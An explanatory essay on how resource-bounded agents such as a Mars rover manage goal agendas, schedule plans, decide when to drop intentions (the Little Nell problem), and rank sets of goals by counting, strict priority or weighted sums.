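# Rational action with limited resources: goal agendas, planners and schedulers

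## The problem of having more goals than resources

Researchers in artificial intelligence, decision theory and the philosophy of action study how an agent can act rationally when its goals would take more time, energy, money or computing power than it has. Examples are a person with one free afternoon and a robot that runs on a battery. The agent has to decide which goals to pursue, how and in what order, and deciding uses up some of the same time and energy.

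On one view, an agent acts rationally when it keeps a list of its goals in order of importance, looks for plans that would achieve them, and carries out the most preferred plans that its resources allow, achieving as many goals as possible, starting with the most important. An action is therefore rational if this procedure yields it for an agent with those goals and resources, even if it isn't the best action anyone could have taken.

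An *agent* is anything that perceives its situation and acts on it, whether a person, a robot or a program. A *goal* is a state that the agent is to bring about or maintain, such as a rock sample in its tube or a battery charged above a safe minimum. The *goal agenda* is the agent's current list of goals, with their ranks, deadlines and status. A *plan* is a set of actions, at least partly ordered, meant to achieve one or more goals. The *planner* is the component that finds plans for given goals, and the *scheduler* decides which plans the agent executes and when.

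A *resource* is anything limited that acting or thinking uses up. A plan is *feasible* if the agent can execute it from its present situation within the available resources and deadlines. A set of plans can be infeasible even if each plan is feasible alone. *Preference* is the ordering the agent uses to choose among feasible plans or sets of plans.

Authors use terms differently, especially "goal". In *GROVE*, a doctoral thesis on how agents revise their intentions, Leask calls everything the agent would like to bring about "desires" and reserves "goals" for a consistent subset of them. The goals on a goal agenda can conflict, so they are closer to Leask's desires.

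### One cycle of the procedure

The cycle starts when a goal enters the agenda, often because somebody puts it there. Most early planning programs were given their goals as problems to solve, but Wilensky (1981) argued in *A Model for Planning in Everyday Situations* that an autonomous planner must also be able to work out its own goals. His design had a "goal detector" that would respond to a power supply running low, for instance, by setting up the goal of dealing with it. A plan generator then produced a plan and an executor carried it out, which makes the design an early form of the cycle described here.

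Next the planner proposes plans, often several for one goal. It does better if it considers the goals together. In Wilensky's example, an agent wants nails and a hammer. The obvious plan for each goal is a trip to the hardware store, so an agent that planned for each separately would make the trip twice.

The scheduler then discards infeasible options and runs the most preferred of those that remain. Leask's model does this with whole courses of action. It combines the steps of several plans into possible joint executions, removes those the agent could not carry out, and ranks the rest by preference.

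The cycle begins again when the world changes. Leask illustrates this with a rover that sets out to collect several rocks on Mars. On the way it notices another interesting rock, which gives it a new goal, and it has to work out whether its container has room. The rock turns out to be the tip of a buried boulder, so no plan for collecting it is feasible and the rover should drop the goal. Later the rover's wheels slip and a different rock falls into the collection bin. The goal of collecting that rock has now been achieved, though not by its plan, and it would be irrational to keep pursuing it.

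### Four jobs and ten hours of battery

A smaller example shows where the definition needs more work. A rover has ten hours of battery and four jobs, which its operators have ranked by importance.

| Goal | Importance | Battery hours needed |
|---|---|---|
| G1 | highest | 6 |
| G2 | second | 5 |
| G3 | third | 4 |
| G4 | lowest | 1 |

The rover does one job at a time, a half-finished job has no value, and doing one job doesn't shorten another. All four jobs would take sixteen hours, which is more time than the rover has, so it must leave out at least one.

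If the scheduler follows the rule "as many goals as possible", it picks G2, G3 and G4, which take 5 + 4 + 1 = 10 hours. No other three jobs fit, because any other three include G1 and take at least eleven hours. If it follows "most important first", it picks G1, which leaves four hours. G2 needs five, so the scheduler skips it and picks G3, which leaves no time for G4.

Both sets are feasible and use the full ten hours of battery, so a rule against waste does not help choose between them. The informal definition combines both rules in a single phrase, which is easy to miss because they agree in many situations. With a twelve-hour battery, for example, taking the jobs in order of importance would give G1, G2 and G4, and three is also the largest number of jobs that would fit. With ten hours the rules conflict, so an agent cannot "run the most preferred feasible plans" without a definition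 of "most preferred" for a set of goals.

Both sets contain G3, so the choice is between G1 and the pair of G2 and G4. Giving up G1 for two less important goals seems perverse if G1 is the purpose of the mission, but so does achieving one fewer goal to keep G1 if it is only slightly more important than G2. The order of importance doesn't distinguish these cases, because it ranks single goals without showing how much more one matters than another. Numerical weights would provide some of that information, and there are other ways to rank sets.

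NASA's Perseverance rover makes choices of this kind. Operators used to send Mars rovers a fixed timetable with generous margins, because nobody could predict exactly how long a drive or a warm-up would take. *In OBP We Trust* (Parjan and Gaines, 2024) cites a study of the Curiosity rover in which activities took 28% less time than allotted, on average. Since October 2023, Perseverance has carried software that builds and revises the schedule on board. The software goes through the activities in priority order and places each one in the first slot it finds that respects the resource limits and the dependencies between activities. It never removes an activity to make room for two others. Given the four jobs above, a procedure of this kind would choose G1 and G3.

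The engineers did not choose this method because it finds the best schedule. Parjan and Gaines acknowledge that it makes an optimal one less likely, and that they accepted this to save computation: the rover's processor runs at 133 MHz, and the scheduling software has to share it with everything else on board. So "most important first" has an attraction that has nothing to do with values. It is cheap to apply. (The software's name is On Board Planner, but in the vocabulary used here it is mainly a scheduler, since people on Earth still decide what the activities are.)

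*Trusted AI on Mars* (Chien, 2025) lists time, energy and data as the rover's limited resources and covers almost two years of use of its scheduling software. By 25 September 2025 the software had completed 10,688 scheduling cycles and executed 11,864 activities. It reschedules when the rover wakes and when an activity fails or ends well before or after its expected time. Operators can also mark activities as optional, to run only if resources are left over. Over about 300 Martian days, 96% of these ran successfully and added about 7.7% to the rover's direct activities. Chien works at the laboratory that built the system and calls this analysis informal, but it suggests how much of a rover's resources a fixed timetable can leave unused.

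The real rover also differs from the example because its motors and instruments need heating before use, and two activities in the same heating zone can share that heating. The resources a job uses therefore depend on which other jobs the scheduler has chosen, so simply adding up the hours for each job no longer works.

### Where the idea came from

The procedure combines two lines of research that had each dealt with half of the problem, a division described in *Plans and Resource-Bounded Practical Reasoning* (Bratman, Israel and Pollack, 1988). Artificial intelligence research on planning automated the search for a sequence of actions that would achieve a given goal, or several goals together, but did not address whether a goal was worth pursuing. Decision theory provided ways to compare options but assumed that the planning needed to produce them had already been done.

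Neither decision theory nor research on planning programs made much allowance for the time its own calculations would take. Decision theory described an agent that picks the option with the highest expected utility (the value of its possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability), and an agent with unlimited computing power could perhaps do that at every instant. Planning programs did take time to plan, but they were typically designed on the assumption that the world would not change meanwhile. Real agents are *resource-bounded*, by which Bratman and his co-authors meant that they cannot perform arbitrarily large computations in constant time. The longer an agent deliberates, the more likely it is that the facts it started from have changed. Herbert Simon had made the general point decades earlier under the name of bounded rationality. Bratman and his co-authors proposed letting the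 plans an agent has already adopted limit what it still needs to think about.

Wilensky's model is one partial exception to the criticism that planning research did not weigh goals. Its general principles included "achieve as many goals as possible" and "maximize the value of the goals achieved", which are close to the two rules that conflict in the rover example. Wilensky ordered them so that they would not compete. When two goals conflict, the planner follows the first principle and tries to achieve both, either by finding other plans or by changing the circumstances that cause the conflict. The rover, for example, might find a route that uses less energy or a way to recharge. The planner applies the second principle only if this fails. It then forms the largest sets of goals that it can achieve together, estimates the value of each set, and picks the most valuable.

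A planner may also settle for part of a goal. Someone who wants to fetch the newspaper from the front lawn and stay dry can run through the rain and get only a little wet. The rover can't do this, because its half-finished jobs have no value. If it can't resolve the conflict another way, its choice of goals depends entirely on the estimates of their worth. Wilensky assumed that all values could be put on a common scale, but admitted that how to assign them was far from resolved.

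John Batali, then a doctoral student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, made a more radical proposal in *A Computational Theory of Rational Action* (Batali, 1985). He argued that rationality only makes sense for finite agents, and rejected the picture of a perfect reasoner that real agents merely approximate. A situation may allow a better action than the one an agent takes, even though that agent has no better option given its abilities and knowledge. Batali turned around the old principle that "ought" implies "can", arguing that an agent ought not to attempt what it cannot do. A robot that cannot weld, for example, should not make plans that require welding. This is why the feasibility test is part of the definition of rationality rather than an engineering detail.

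Batali's other main claim was that "thinking is a kind of doing". Deliberation happens in a physical body and takes time, so a theory of what to do must also cover when to deliberate and for how long. An agent under time pressure must often commit to an action it would have rejected after longer thought, and doing so can be rational. In the rover example, if comparing the possible sets of jobs used one hour of battery, nine hours would remain, too few for either of the options being compared (G1 with G3, or G2 with G3 and G4).

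If an agent must deliberate before every action, and deliberation is itself an action, then it must first deliberate about whether to deliberate, and so on without end, so it would never act. Batali knew this objection from the philosophers Gilbert Ryle and Hubert Dreyfus, and replied that the chain must stop at responses the agent makes without deliberating. The agent has some of these responses from the start. It "wires in" others after working out what to do in a given type of situation, often by analogy with what it did before. A wired-in response will sometimes be wrong for a particular case, but setting it up may still have been reasonable, given what the agent knew and how long it had to think.

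Batali planned to find out by experiment how many such responses an agent needs before it can act at all, using a program that would drive a simulated car with a faulty map and a limited supply of petrol. The document, a thesis proposal, argues for judging an agent by a procedure that it can actually carry out. It reports no results, because the program was far from finished, and it contains no ranked agenda.

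The same idea has come back with agents built on large language models. In *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science*, Ian Foster (2026) proposes that computer science treat agency as a basic concept alongside the process, the operating system's unit of running computation. "A process executes a program; an agent pursues a goal", he writes, and the agent does so with bounded resources. An operating system limits a process from outside and stops it when it exceeds the limit, whereas an agent, on Foster's account, has to reason about its own budget, including how much computation, money, risk and human attention to spend on deciding.

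Foster describes an agent as having four parts: a specification of its goals, a generator that produces courses of action while the agent runs, a memory, and an interface to its environment. The generator does a planner's job under harder conditions. A classical planner searched a model of the world that engineers had written beforehand, while the new kind of agent must also find out while acting what a tool will do and whether an action can be undone. Foster notes that an agent's goals often conflict and that it will have to make trade-offs, but he offers the four parts as a conceptual scheme and leaves the formal model to later research. The scheme has no rule for choosing among goals, so it doesn't determine whether the rover should do G1 and G3 or instead do G2, G3 and G4.

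## What a goal agenda contains

To choose among its goals, an agent needs a record of them. For each goal, the agenda holds its content, rank, deadline and status, and any plan the agent has for it. Suppose the rover follows "most important first" and has chosen G1 and G3. At the start of the day its agenda would look like this:

| Goal | Content | Rank | Deadline | Status | Plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
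| G1 | Job 1 finished | 1 | Hour 10 | Active | 6 hours, running |
| G2 | Job 2 finished | 2 | Hour 10 | Suspended | 5 hours, not adopted |
| G3 | Job 3 finished | 3 | Hour 10 | Pending | 4 hours, next in line |
| G4 | Job 4 finished | 4 | Hour 10 | Suspended | 1 hour, not adopted |

*An operational semantics for the goal life-cycle in BDI agents* (Harland, Morley and colleagues, 2013) describes a similar record for BDI agents, which are programs built from beliefs, desires and intentions. The record contains an identifier, the goal's type and status, the plan now running, and rules for changing the status. It has no rank, because the paper doesn't cover prioritisation, and a deadline appears only as part of the goal's failure condition.

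Researchers also use "agenda" in two other senses. In work on 3APL, a programming language for agents, the agenda is the list of plans that the agent is currently carrying out. Winikoff, Padgham and colleagues point out in *Declarative & Procedural Goals in Intelligent Agent Systems* that 3APL defines a goal as simply a procedure, so in 3APL a list of goals and a list of plans are much the same. In Jana Koehler and Jörg Hoffmann's agenda-driven planner, the planner must solve every part of one problem, and the agenda is the order in which it tackles them, regardless of their importance. To build a tower with block A on B and B on C, the planner puts B on C first, because otherwise it would have to take A off again.

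### Desires, goals and intentions

Like desires, goals can conflict, so G1 and G2 can both be on the agenda even though the battery can't cover both. An intention requires a goal, a plan and a commitment to that plan. *The Little Nell Problem* (Thomason 2016) gives the example of someone who badly wants to get into the Guinness Book of Records. This desire isn't an intention until the person has a way to do it. Even a finished plan is only a recommendation until the agent commits to it. In the table, G1 and G3 are intentions, while G2 has a plan that the rover has not adopted.

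Commitment affects how the agent thinks from then on. *Intention Is Commitment with Expectation* (Creel, 2005) lists four effects, taken from the computer scientist Michael Wooldridge. The agent looks for ways to carry out the intention. It keeps the intention until it believes that success is impossible or that the original reason has gone. It stops considering options that conflict with the intention. It also expects to succeed, and this expectation causes the trouble in the Little Nell story below.

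Winikoff and colleagues require a rational agent's goals to be persistent, not yet achieved, possible, consistent with each other, and known to the agent. An agenda that contains both G1 and G2 fails the consistency requirement if the rover has to pursue all its goals at once. But Winikoff and colleagues also describe GOAL, an agent language in which an agent may hold two contradictory goals because it can achieve one now and the other later. Consistency therefore seems a better test for the goals an agent has chosen to pursue together than for the whole agenda.

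A goal also needs to specify a state, not just an activity. Winikoff and colleagues imagine a hungry cat that plans a route to some food on a table. If somebody moves the food, the cat can complete its plan and still have nothing to eat. If it finds food on a shelf along the way, it can stop early. A cat that kept track of only its plan would stop too soon in the first case and continue unnecessarily in the second. Harland and colleagues cite a scenario based on a real incident with the Sojourner rover on Mars. The rover had instructions to back up to a rock called Soufflé, place an instrument on it, take measurements and drive on. It ended up in the wrong position, so the instrument collected no useful data, and the rover could not go back.

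Their version of that goal has three conditions: one for starting (it is dawn), one for success (the rover has explored Soufflé) and one for failure (it is dusk and the rover hasn't explored Soufflé). This is an *achievement goal*, which ends once the agent reaches the desired state.

A *maintenance goal* is a goal to keep something true, such as a battery charge of at least 10%. It causes no activity while the charge is adequate. In one example, a rover adopts a recovery goal of reaching 30% if the charge falls below 10%, and a preventive goal of reaching 60% if it predicts that the charge will fall that low. Both are ordinary achievement goals, so the planner needs no special method for them. The maintenance goal has no success condition and stays on the agenda unless the battery fails.

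### How goals get onto the agenda

Operators gave the rover its four jobs, but goals can arise in other ways. Sardina and Padgham, in *Goals in the Context of BDI Plan Failure and Planning*, list requests from other agents, social obligations, the agent's own desires, and subgoals that a plan for another goal creates (to quench your thirst, buy a drink). Their agent language includes rules that generate goals from beliefs. For example, a cleaning robot that believes the room is dirty and that it has nothing else to do considers adopting the goal of a clean room. An agent in this language adopts a goal only if it has a relevant plan.

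An agent that sets its own goals may generate more of them than it can think about. Norman (1997), in *Motivation-based direction of planning attention in agents with goal autonomy*, uses the term "cognitive overload" for the point at which bookkeeping and search become the agent's main activity. Deciding which goals deserve attention also takes time, so the agent needs a quick way to do it.

In *Alarms*, Norman and Long propose attaching an alarm to each goal. The alarm's intensity changes over time, and the agent considers the goal only when the intensity reaches a threshold shared by all goals. To set an alarm, the agent estimates the earliest sensible time to act, the deadline, how long the work will take, and how important the goal is. The intensity then rises linearly from the earliest sensible time to the latest time the agent could start and still meet the deadline. More important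 goals have a higher maximum intensity.

G3 takes four hours and has to be finished by hour 10, so the latest start is hour 6. Suppose the intensity of its alarm rises by one point an hour, from 2 at hour 0 to 8 at hour 6. With a threshold of 5, the rover would first consider G3 at hour 3. The threshold rises as the rover gets busier. With a threshold of 7 it would wait until hour 5, and with a threshold of 9 it would never consider G3. A busy agent therefore ignores its less important goals or considers them only shortly before they must be started.

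The agent reads each alarm as if the time already committed to other work had passed. Once the rover has committed six hours to G1, it uses the intensity G3's alarm will have at hour 6, which is the maximum of 8. With a threshold of 5 or 7, it would then consider G3 immediately, which is sensible because G3 now has to start as soon as G1 ends.

An opportunity to achieve a goal, or a danger to it, temporarily increases the goal's intensity. When the agent adopts a goal, the intensity falls, then builds up again and later prompts the agent to reconsider the goal. Some goals come back without any decision. In Norman and Long's example, a warehouse agent restocks a commodity every Thursday and normally doesn't need to think about it for the rest of the week.

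Norman and Long tested the mechanism on a simulated warehouse agent. The mechanism depends on the agent's estimates. If G3 actually took five hours, an alarm based on an estimate of four would reach its maximum an hour too late, unless the rover noticed the danger in time. The alarm also determines only what the agent thinks about, so the agent may still decide against the goal.

Luc Beaudoin and Aaron Sloman had worked on the same problem in terms of *motives*. In their design, a motive has an "insistence", a rough estimate of its importance and urgency, and it gets the agent's attention only if its insistence is high enough to pass a filter. Sloman described such a filter as "fast but stupid". It has to be crude, because examining every motive carefully would use up the attention the filter is meant to save. Norman and Long put more weight on time. An agent often learns of a goal long before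 it should act on it, and an alarm can keep the goal from taking up the agent's attention until then.

### The life cycle of a goal

A goal on the agenda can change status many times. Harland and colleagues use four main statuses: pending, monitoring (for maintenance goals only), active and suspended. The table lists the condition for each change.

| From | To | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| New | Pending | The agent decides to consider the goal |
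| Pending | Active (achievement goal) or monitoring (maintenance goal) | The goal's starting condition holds and the agent decides to begin |
| Monitoring | Active | The maintained condition has failed, or the agent predicts that it will |
| Active | Monitoring | The recovery or preventive goal has succeeded |
| Pending, monitoring or active | Suspended | The agent decides to pause |
| Suspended | Pending, monitoring or active | The agent decides to resume, usually because a condition it had set for looking at the goal again has come true |
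| Any of the four | Aborted | The agent decides to end the goal after any necessary clean-up |
| Any of the four | Dropped | The goal has succeeded or failed, the agent can find no plan for it, or the agent decides to give it up |

Dropping a goal ends it and its plans immediately. Aborting a goal lets the agent tidy up first. For example, a rover that abandons a scientific job would notify mission control. In each cycle, the agent updates its beliefs, makes every change of goal status that is due, finds plans for active goals that lack them, and only then acts.

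Harland and colleagues chose to have the agent drop an achievement goal when it can find no plan for it. They considered suspending the goal in case a plan turned up later, but expected that this could leave the agent with many suspended goals. Winikoff and colleagues argue that the agent should try again when only a single plan has failed, since the goal may still be achievable.

An agent should give up a subgoal more readily than the goal it serves. In Sardina and Padgham's example, a thirsty agent goes to a shop to buy a can of soda and finds that the shop has sold out of soda but has bottled water. The agent should give up on the soda but keep the goal of quenching its thirst. An agent written in one of the earlier languages they discuss might abandon both goals, and an agent written in another might wait indefinitely for more soda.

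Whether a goal is suspended or dropped matters for the rover too. If G1 took 28% less time than allotted, as Curiosity's activities did on average, the rover would finish it in about 4.3 hours and have 5.7 hours left, which is enough for G2. The rover could then choose G2 instead of G3 if it had suspended G2 until spare battery became available, but not if it had dropped G2, because G2 would no longer be on its agenda.

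Many of the conditions in the table include a decision by the agent, but Harland and colleagues deal only with the consequences of those decisions. For example, if the agent suspends a goal, it should also suspend the subgoals. Whether the rover should suspend G2 or G1 depends on how it compares their ranks.

### When to drop a goal: the Little Nell problem

It seems reasonable to drop a goal once you believe it will be achieved. In Thomason's example, Alex intends to buy beer for the weekend until a friend says she will bring some. Alex then no longer has a reason to go to the shop.

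McDermott (1982), in *A Temporal Logic for Reasoning About Processes and Plans*, showed how the rule can go wrong. In Thomason's telling, Dudley learns that Nell is tied to a railway track and a train is coming. He has time to rescue her, so he forms an intention to do it. Because he is confident of carrying out his intentions, he now believes that Nell will be saved. There is no point in intending something that will happen anyway, so he drops the intention, and the train hits Nell. A robot that followed the same rule would make the same mistake. In Creel's version, dropping the intention puts Nell back in danger, so Dudley forms it again, drops it again, and so on without end.

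Agents need to believe that their plans will succeed to be able to plan. Thomason points out that someone who intends to spend August in London can arrange to see a play there only by assuming that they will be in London. He therefore accepts that Dudley should believe his plan will succeed, and looks for a better rule for dropping intentions instead of rejecting that belief.

McDermott saw that Dudley needs to represent that Nell will die *unless* he saves her, but considered "unless" too difficult a concept for his logic and didn't formalise a solution.

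Andrew Haas proposed in 1985 that Dudley's reason for acting is the belief that Nell *might* die. Dudley still holds that belief after deciding to save her, since there is still a possible future in which she dies. Thomason objects that this gives agents far too many reasons to act. Alex's friend might forget the beer, but it is still reasonable for Alex to change his plans. A share price might rise and might fall, which on Haas's account would be a reason both to buy and to sell.

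A third repair makes intentions harder to drop. *Intention is choice with commitment*, by Cohen and Levesque, treats an intention as a persistent goal, which an agent keeps until it believes the goal is achieved or impossible. Dudley's belief that he *will* save Nell meets neither condition, so he keeps trying. Creel encoded the story in a program based on a modified version of this theory, and its agent formed the intention and carried out the rescue.

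Thomason thinks this makes the agent too stubborn. He lists several other good reasons to drop an intention, such as learning that it would keep the agent from achieving a more important goal, or that the reason for wanting the goal no longer holds. He grants that persistence may suit a robot that takes its main goals from commands, but considers it too inflexible for an agent that forms its own. The rover is between the two, since its operators set its jobs but it has to choose among them when they conflict.

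Thomason's own solution returns to McDermott's "unless". An agent drops its intention to achieve a goal if it believes that the goal would be achieved even if it acted on none of its plans for that goal. Alex can then forget about the beer, while Dudley has to keep his intention. Two similar rules fail. "Drop the goal if it would be achieved even if you did nothing" is too vague, because Dudley would always be doing something, such as making breakfast. "Drop it if it would be achieved even if you didn't carry out this plan" is too specific. If Dudley could reach Nell by two routes, he would still save her by the second if he didn't carry out the first plan, so under this rule he would drop the first plan for no good reason.

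Thomason argues that the rule is also practical. If Dudley planned to have breakfast and read a novel, he would only have to check what would happen to Nell if he did. Alternatively, an agent can store the reasons for its beliefs about the future and check whether they include its own intended actions. The rover expects to achieve G1 only because it is carrying out a plan for G1, so this expectation is not a reason to stop.

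The rule still doesn't settle one case. Suppose Dudley and a colleague, Dick Daring, each promise to save Nell if the other doesn't, but then can't communicate. Each can conclude that she would be saved without him, and if both do, neither goes. If each foresees that the other will reason this way, both go, and if they think one step further, neither does. Thomason doesn't count this against his rule, because common sense doesn't settle the case either.

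## Ranking goals and ranking sets of goals

The agenda ranks single goals, but the rover has to choose between sets of goals. Endriss (2011) notes in *Ranking Sets of Objects* that, in general, an order on single objects implies nothing about how to rank sets of those objects.

One reason is that a set can stand for different things. In their survey *Ranking Sets of Objects*, Barberà, Bossert and Pattanaik (2001) ask how an agent that prefers x to y should rank x alone, y alone, and the two together. They find a reasonable interpretation for each of six answers. If chance will pick one member of the set, the pair belongs between x and y. If the agent will pick one member later, the pair is at least as good as x alone. If the agent gets every member, the answer depends on whether x and y are good or bad, since two good things are better than one and two bad things are worse.

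A set of goals is of this last kind, because the agent means to achieve every goal in it, and each goal on the agenda is worth achieving. Two principles then seem safe. Adding a goal makes a set better, and so does replacing a goal with a more important one. Barberà and colleagues call the second principle "responsiveness". The rover's four jobs form sixteen sets, including the empty one, and eleven of these fit into ten hours. The two principles rule out nine of the eleven. For example, G1 with G4 is worse than G1 with G3, because G3 is more important than G4. The two remaining sets are G1 with G3, and G2 with G3 and G4.

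### Three rules for comparing sets

*Counting* ranks one set above another if it contains more goals, however important they are.

*Strict priority* compares two sets of goals by the most important goal that only one of them contains. The set with that goal ranks higher, whatever else is in the other set. Authors also call this rule *lexicographic* because dictionaries similarly order words by the first letter on which they differ.

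A *weighted sum* gives each goal a numerical weight and ranks sets by the total weight of their goals. If G1 has weight w₁ and G3 has weight w₃, the value of the set {G1, G3} is w₁ + w₃.

| | G1, G3 | G2, G3, G4 | Better set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting | 2 goals | 3 goals | G2, G3, G4 |
| Strict priority | has G1 | lacks G1 | G1, G3 |
| Weights 10, 8, 6, 3 | 16 | 17 | G2, G3, G4 |
| Weights 8, 4, 2, 1 | 10 | 7 | G1, G3 |

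Counting is a weighted sum in which all the weights are equal. Strict priority is also equivalent to a weighted sum, provided that each goal weighs more than all the less important goals put together. When two sets differ, the one containing the most important goal they don't share then has the higher total, because the less important goals in the other set can't add up to that goal's weight.

The condition is also necessary. Strict priority ranks G1 above the set of G2, G3 and G4, so a weighted sum that always gives the same ranking must have w₁ > w₂ + w₃ + w₄. The same argument gives w₂ > w₃ + w₄ and w₃ > w₄. The weights 8, 4, 2 and 1 satisfy all three inequalities. The weights 10, 8, 6 and 3 violate the first, because 10 is less than 17.

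Whole-number weights can reproduce strict priority if they start at 1 for the bottom goal and double at each step up the list. No smaller whole numbers work, so with twenty goals the top goal needs a weight of 524,288.

The rover could make the same choice with much less extreme weights. G1 only has to outweigh G2 and G4 together, and with weights of 10, 8, 6 and 3 it falls just short, at 10 against 11. If G1 had a weight of 12, G1 with G3 would win by 18 to 17, and 12 is well below what strict priority requires. An agent can therefore put its most important goal first on a particular day without having to accept that no number of lesser goals could ever outweigh it.

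### What the weights mean

The operators' ranking of the goals doesn't determine how the two sets compare, because weights that agree with the ranking can give different results. If G1 gets four points, G2 three, G3 two and G4 one, both sets score 6. Squaring the points gives 16, 9, 4 and 1, and the set of G1 and G3 wins by 20 to 14. Taking square roots of the points gives 2, 1.73, 1.41 and 1, and the set of G2, G3 and G4 wins by about 4.1 to 3.4.

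*Rationality and its Roles in Reasoning* (Doyle, 1992) explains the difference using two kinds of utility. Ordinal utility numbers only put alternatives in order. It makes no sense to add them, or to call an alternative that scores 10 twice as good as one that scores 5, just as the tenth smallest person in a room isn't necessarily twice as tall as the fifth smallest. Cardinal utility numbers measure amounts, so an agent can add and subtract them. A weighted sum needs cardinal utilities.

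The zero point of the weights also matters. Multiplying every weight by the same positive number doesn't change how sets rank, but adding the same positive amount to every weight favours larger sets. If each of the weights 8, 4, 2 and 1 increases by ten, the rover's two sets score 30 and 37, and the choice reverses. A weight of zero therefore has to mean that achieving the goal is worth no more than achieving nothing.

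One way to find suitable weights is to ask the operators to compare sets of goals directly, for example whether they would give up G1 to get G2 and G4. The answer to that question alone determines the rover's choice for the day. Weights store many such answers compactly, since four numbers are enough to rank all sixteen sets.

Some rankings of sets don't fit any weights, even though they look coherent. Suppose an agent can rank all sets, never ranks a set below achieving nothing, and prefers achieving every goal to achieving none. Suppose also that adding the same goals to two sets never changes which is better. With up to four goals, these conditions guarantee that suitable weights exist. With five, they don't, as Kraft, Pratt and Seidenberg showed in 1959. Barberà and colleagues give an example with five objects, here called A to E, in which the agent makes these four judgements:

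| Better set | Worse set |
|---|---|
| B, C, E | A, D |
| A, E | B, C |
| C, D | B, E |
| B | C, E |

If weights existed, the total for the left column would have to be greater than the total for the right. But both columns contain A and D once and B, C and E twice, so the totals are equal. No single judgement is unreasonable, and the problem appears only when all four are added together. An agent that uses a weighted sum can't have this combination of preferences, but that seems a minor drawback compared with the benefit of replacing a long table with a short one.

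Barberà and colleagues report a theorem by Walter Bossert on how an agent that has only a ranking of individual items can compare sets of a fixed size. An example is a college choosing students to fill a fixed number of places. The theorem assumes responsiveness, and also that replacing the students with others in the same relative order never changes a comparison. If there are more than twice as many applicants as places, the college has to compare classes position by position. It can start with the best student in each class, the worst, or any other position, and the first position on which the classes differ decides the comparison.

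With two places and five applicants, for example, the college has only two possible rules. Comparing the best students first puts the class of the first and fifth applicants above the class of the second and third. Comparing the worst students first reverses that order. No rule based on ranks alone can balance the advantage at the top against the disadvantage at the bottom. The theorem doesn't settle the rover's case, where the two sets differ in size, but it shows how few rules are available to an agent that can only rank its goals.

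### Going down the list

Strict priority is easy to apply. The agent goes down its agenda and takes each goal that still fits, as the rover did when it chose G1 and G3. This finds the best feasible set under strict priority if the order of importance is total (it ranks every pair of goals, without ties) and every subset of a feasible set is also feasible.

To prove this, let S be the set of goals the agent selects, and suppose that some other feasible set T ranks above it. The most important goal on which they differ must then be in T but not in S. When the agent reached that goal, it had already taken exactly the more important goals that T contains, because S and T agree on those. Those goals together with the new one form a subset of T, so they are feasible, and the agent would have taken the new goal. But that goal is not in S, so no such T exists.

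With twenty goals, the agent needs only twenty feasibility tests, although there are more than a million possible sets of goals. A single test can still be hard if it involves finding a schedule.

The condition on subsets fails when achieving one goal makes another possible. Suppose G1 took twelve hours, and G4 was to clean the rover's solar panels, which would take one hour and add three hours of charge. G1 and G4 together would be feasible, because they would need thirteen hours and the rover would have thirteen, but G1 alone would not be. An agent going down the list would reject G1 at the first step and never come back to it.

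Ties cause a different failure. Suppose G1 and G2 were equally important and both still ranked above G3 and G4. If the rover happened to take G1 first, it would end up with G1 and G3. If it took G2 first, it would have time for G3 and G4 as well. The second result is better, because G2 is as good as G1 and the rover also achieves G4.

When some goals are equally important, the agent can apply strict priority by comparing how many goals each set contains at the highest level of importance, then at the next level, and so on. If all the goals are equally important, it only has to count the goals in each set. When time is the only limit and jobs don't affect each other's length, taking the shortest job first within each level finds the best set, since it achieves the most goals at that level and leaves the most time for the rest. With two limited resources, this method may not work, because the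 job that needs less time may need more data storage. The agent may then have to search through combinations of goals.

### Goals that nobody has ranked

Two goals can also lack a ranking because nobody knows how to compare them, which is different from a tie. If G1 and G2 were exactly tied, making G1 slightly more valuable would put it ahead. But if the operators couldn't compare a geological job with an atmospheric one, a slight improvement in either would probably not help them rank the two. An order that leaves such pairs unranked is a *partial order*.

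*The Rationale behind the Concept of Goal* (Governatori, Olivieri and colleagues, 2015) gives an example of an agent who can't resolve such a gap. Alice has a list of options for Saturday: visit John, otherwise visit her parents, otherwise watch a film. She also has a rule against visiting John when he is sick. If John is sick on a Saturday and she can't say whether the list or the rule takes precedence, then in the paper's logic neither gives her a preferred outcome.

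Such caution can leave an agent worse off. In *Impediments to Universal Preference-Based Default Theories*, Doyle and Wellman (1991) adapt the story of Buridan's ass. A hungry donkey prefers nearby food to distant food and apples to hay, but it has to choose between nearby hay and distant apples. If it waits until it has resolved the conflict, it will starve. Similarly, a rover that did nothing because G1 and G2 were unranked would waste its battery.

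Instead, the agent can put the goals it can't compare in any order consistent with the comparisons it has, and then go down the list. Putting G1 first gives G1 and G3, and putting G2 first gives G2, G3 and G4. If G1 and G2 were tied, the agent could call the second set better, but here it has no basis for that because it can't say that G2 is as good as G1. Both choices are defensible and better than doing nothing.

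### Importance and urgency

A goal's rank on the agenda shows its importance, not its urgency. Doyle (1988), in *Artificial Intelligence and Rational Self-Government*, separates preferences, which concern what an agent desires more, from priorities, which concern what it intends to do earlier. People commonly use "priority" for both, and "strict priority", despite its name, is a rule about importance.

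Suppose G4 had to be finished by hour 1. With a twelve-hour battery, the rover would choose G1, G2 and G4 under strict priority, and would do G4 first to meet the deadline, even though G4 would still be its least important goal. With a ten-hour battery, the rover should leave G4 out. If it did G4 first because of the deadline, it would have nine hours left, and only three after G1, which is too little for G2 or G3. It would finish with G1 and G4, one of the sets that the two principles at the start ruled out.

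Norman and Long's alarms combine importance with urgency, which makes sense for deciding what to think about next. When an agent is choosing which goals to give up, a deadline matters because it limits what is feasible, but it doesn't make a goal more valuable.

### Goals worth more or less together

All three rules assume that achieving a goal adds the same value whatever else the agent achieves. Barberà and colleagues describe a weaker condition, *separability*, which requires only that adding a desirable object improve any set. In one of their examples, every object is desirable in this sense. The agent prefers z alone to y alone, but prefers x with y to x with z. No weights fit this ranking, because z would have to weigh more than y for the first preference and less than y for the second.

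Preferences like this are common. Sealing a sample tube may be worth less than taking a photograph if the tube is empty, but more if it contains a rock. In *Compact preference representation and combinatorial vote*, Lang gives the example of a dinner where the choice of wine depends on the main dish.

An agent can represent such effects by adding a correction for each pair of goals that interact. With weights of 10, 8, 6 and 3, the rover prefers G2, G3 and G4, which total 17, to G1 and G3, which total 16. If G2 and G4 would collect some of the same information, making the pair worth two points less than the sum of their weights, the larger set would score 15 and the rover should choose G1 and G3. Corrections can also be positive. With weights of 8, 4, 2 and 1, a four-point bonus for achieving both G2 and G4 would raise the larger set's score from 7 to 11, above the other set's 10.

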